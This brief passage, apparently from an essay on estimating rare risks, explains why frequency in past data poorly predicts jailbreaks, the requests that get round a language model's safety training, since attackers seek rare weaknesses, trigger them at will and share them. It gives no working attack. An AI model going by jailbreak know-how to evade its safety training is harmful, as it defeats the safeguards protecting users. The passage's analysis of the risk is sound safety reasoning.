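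Selection also relies on future cases resembling past ones. That is roughly true of roads, because trucks don't cross highways to exploit a weakness in a car's network. But some people look for jailbreaks, which are requests that get round a language model's safety training. An attacker who finds a weakness that would appear once in a billion ordinary conversations can trigger it at will and share it with others. Frequency in past data, on which the missing-mass estimate and Feldman's τ both depend, is a very poor guide to that risk. Kutasov's team considers it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, but attackers can then look for another one.
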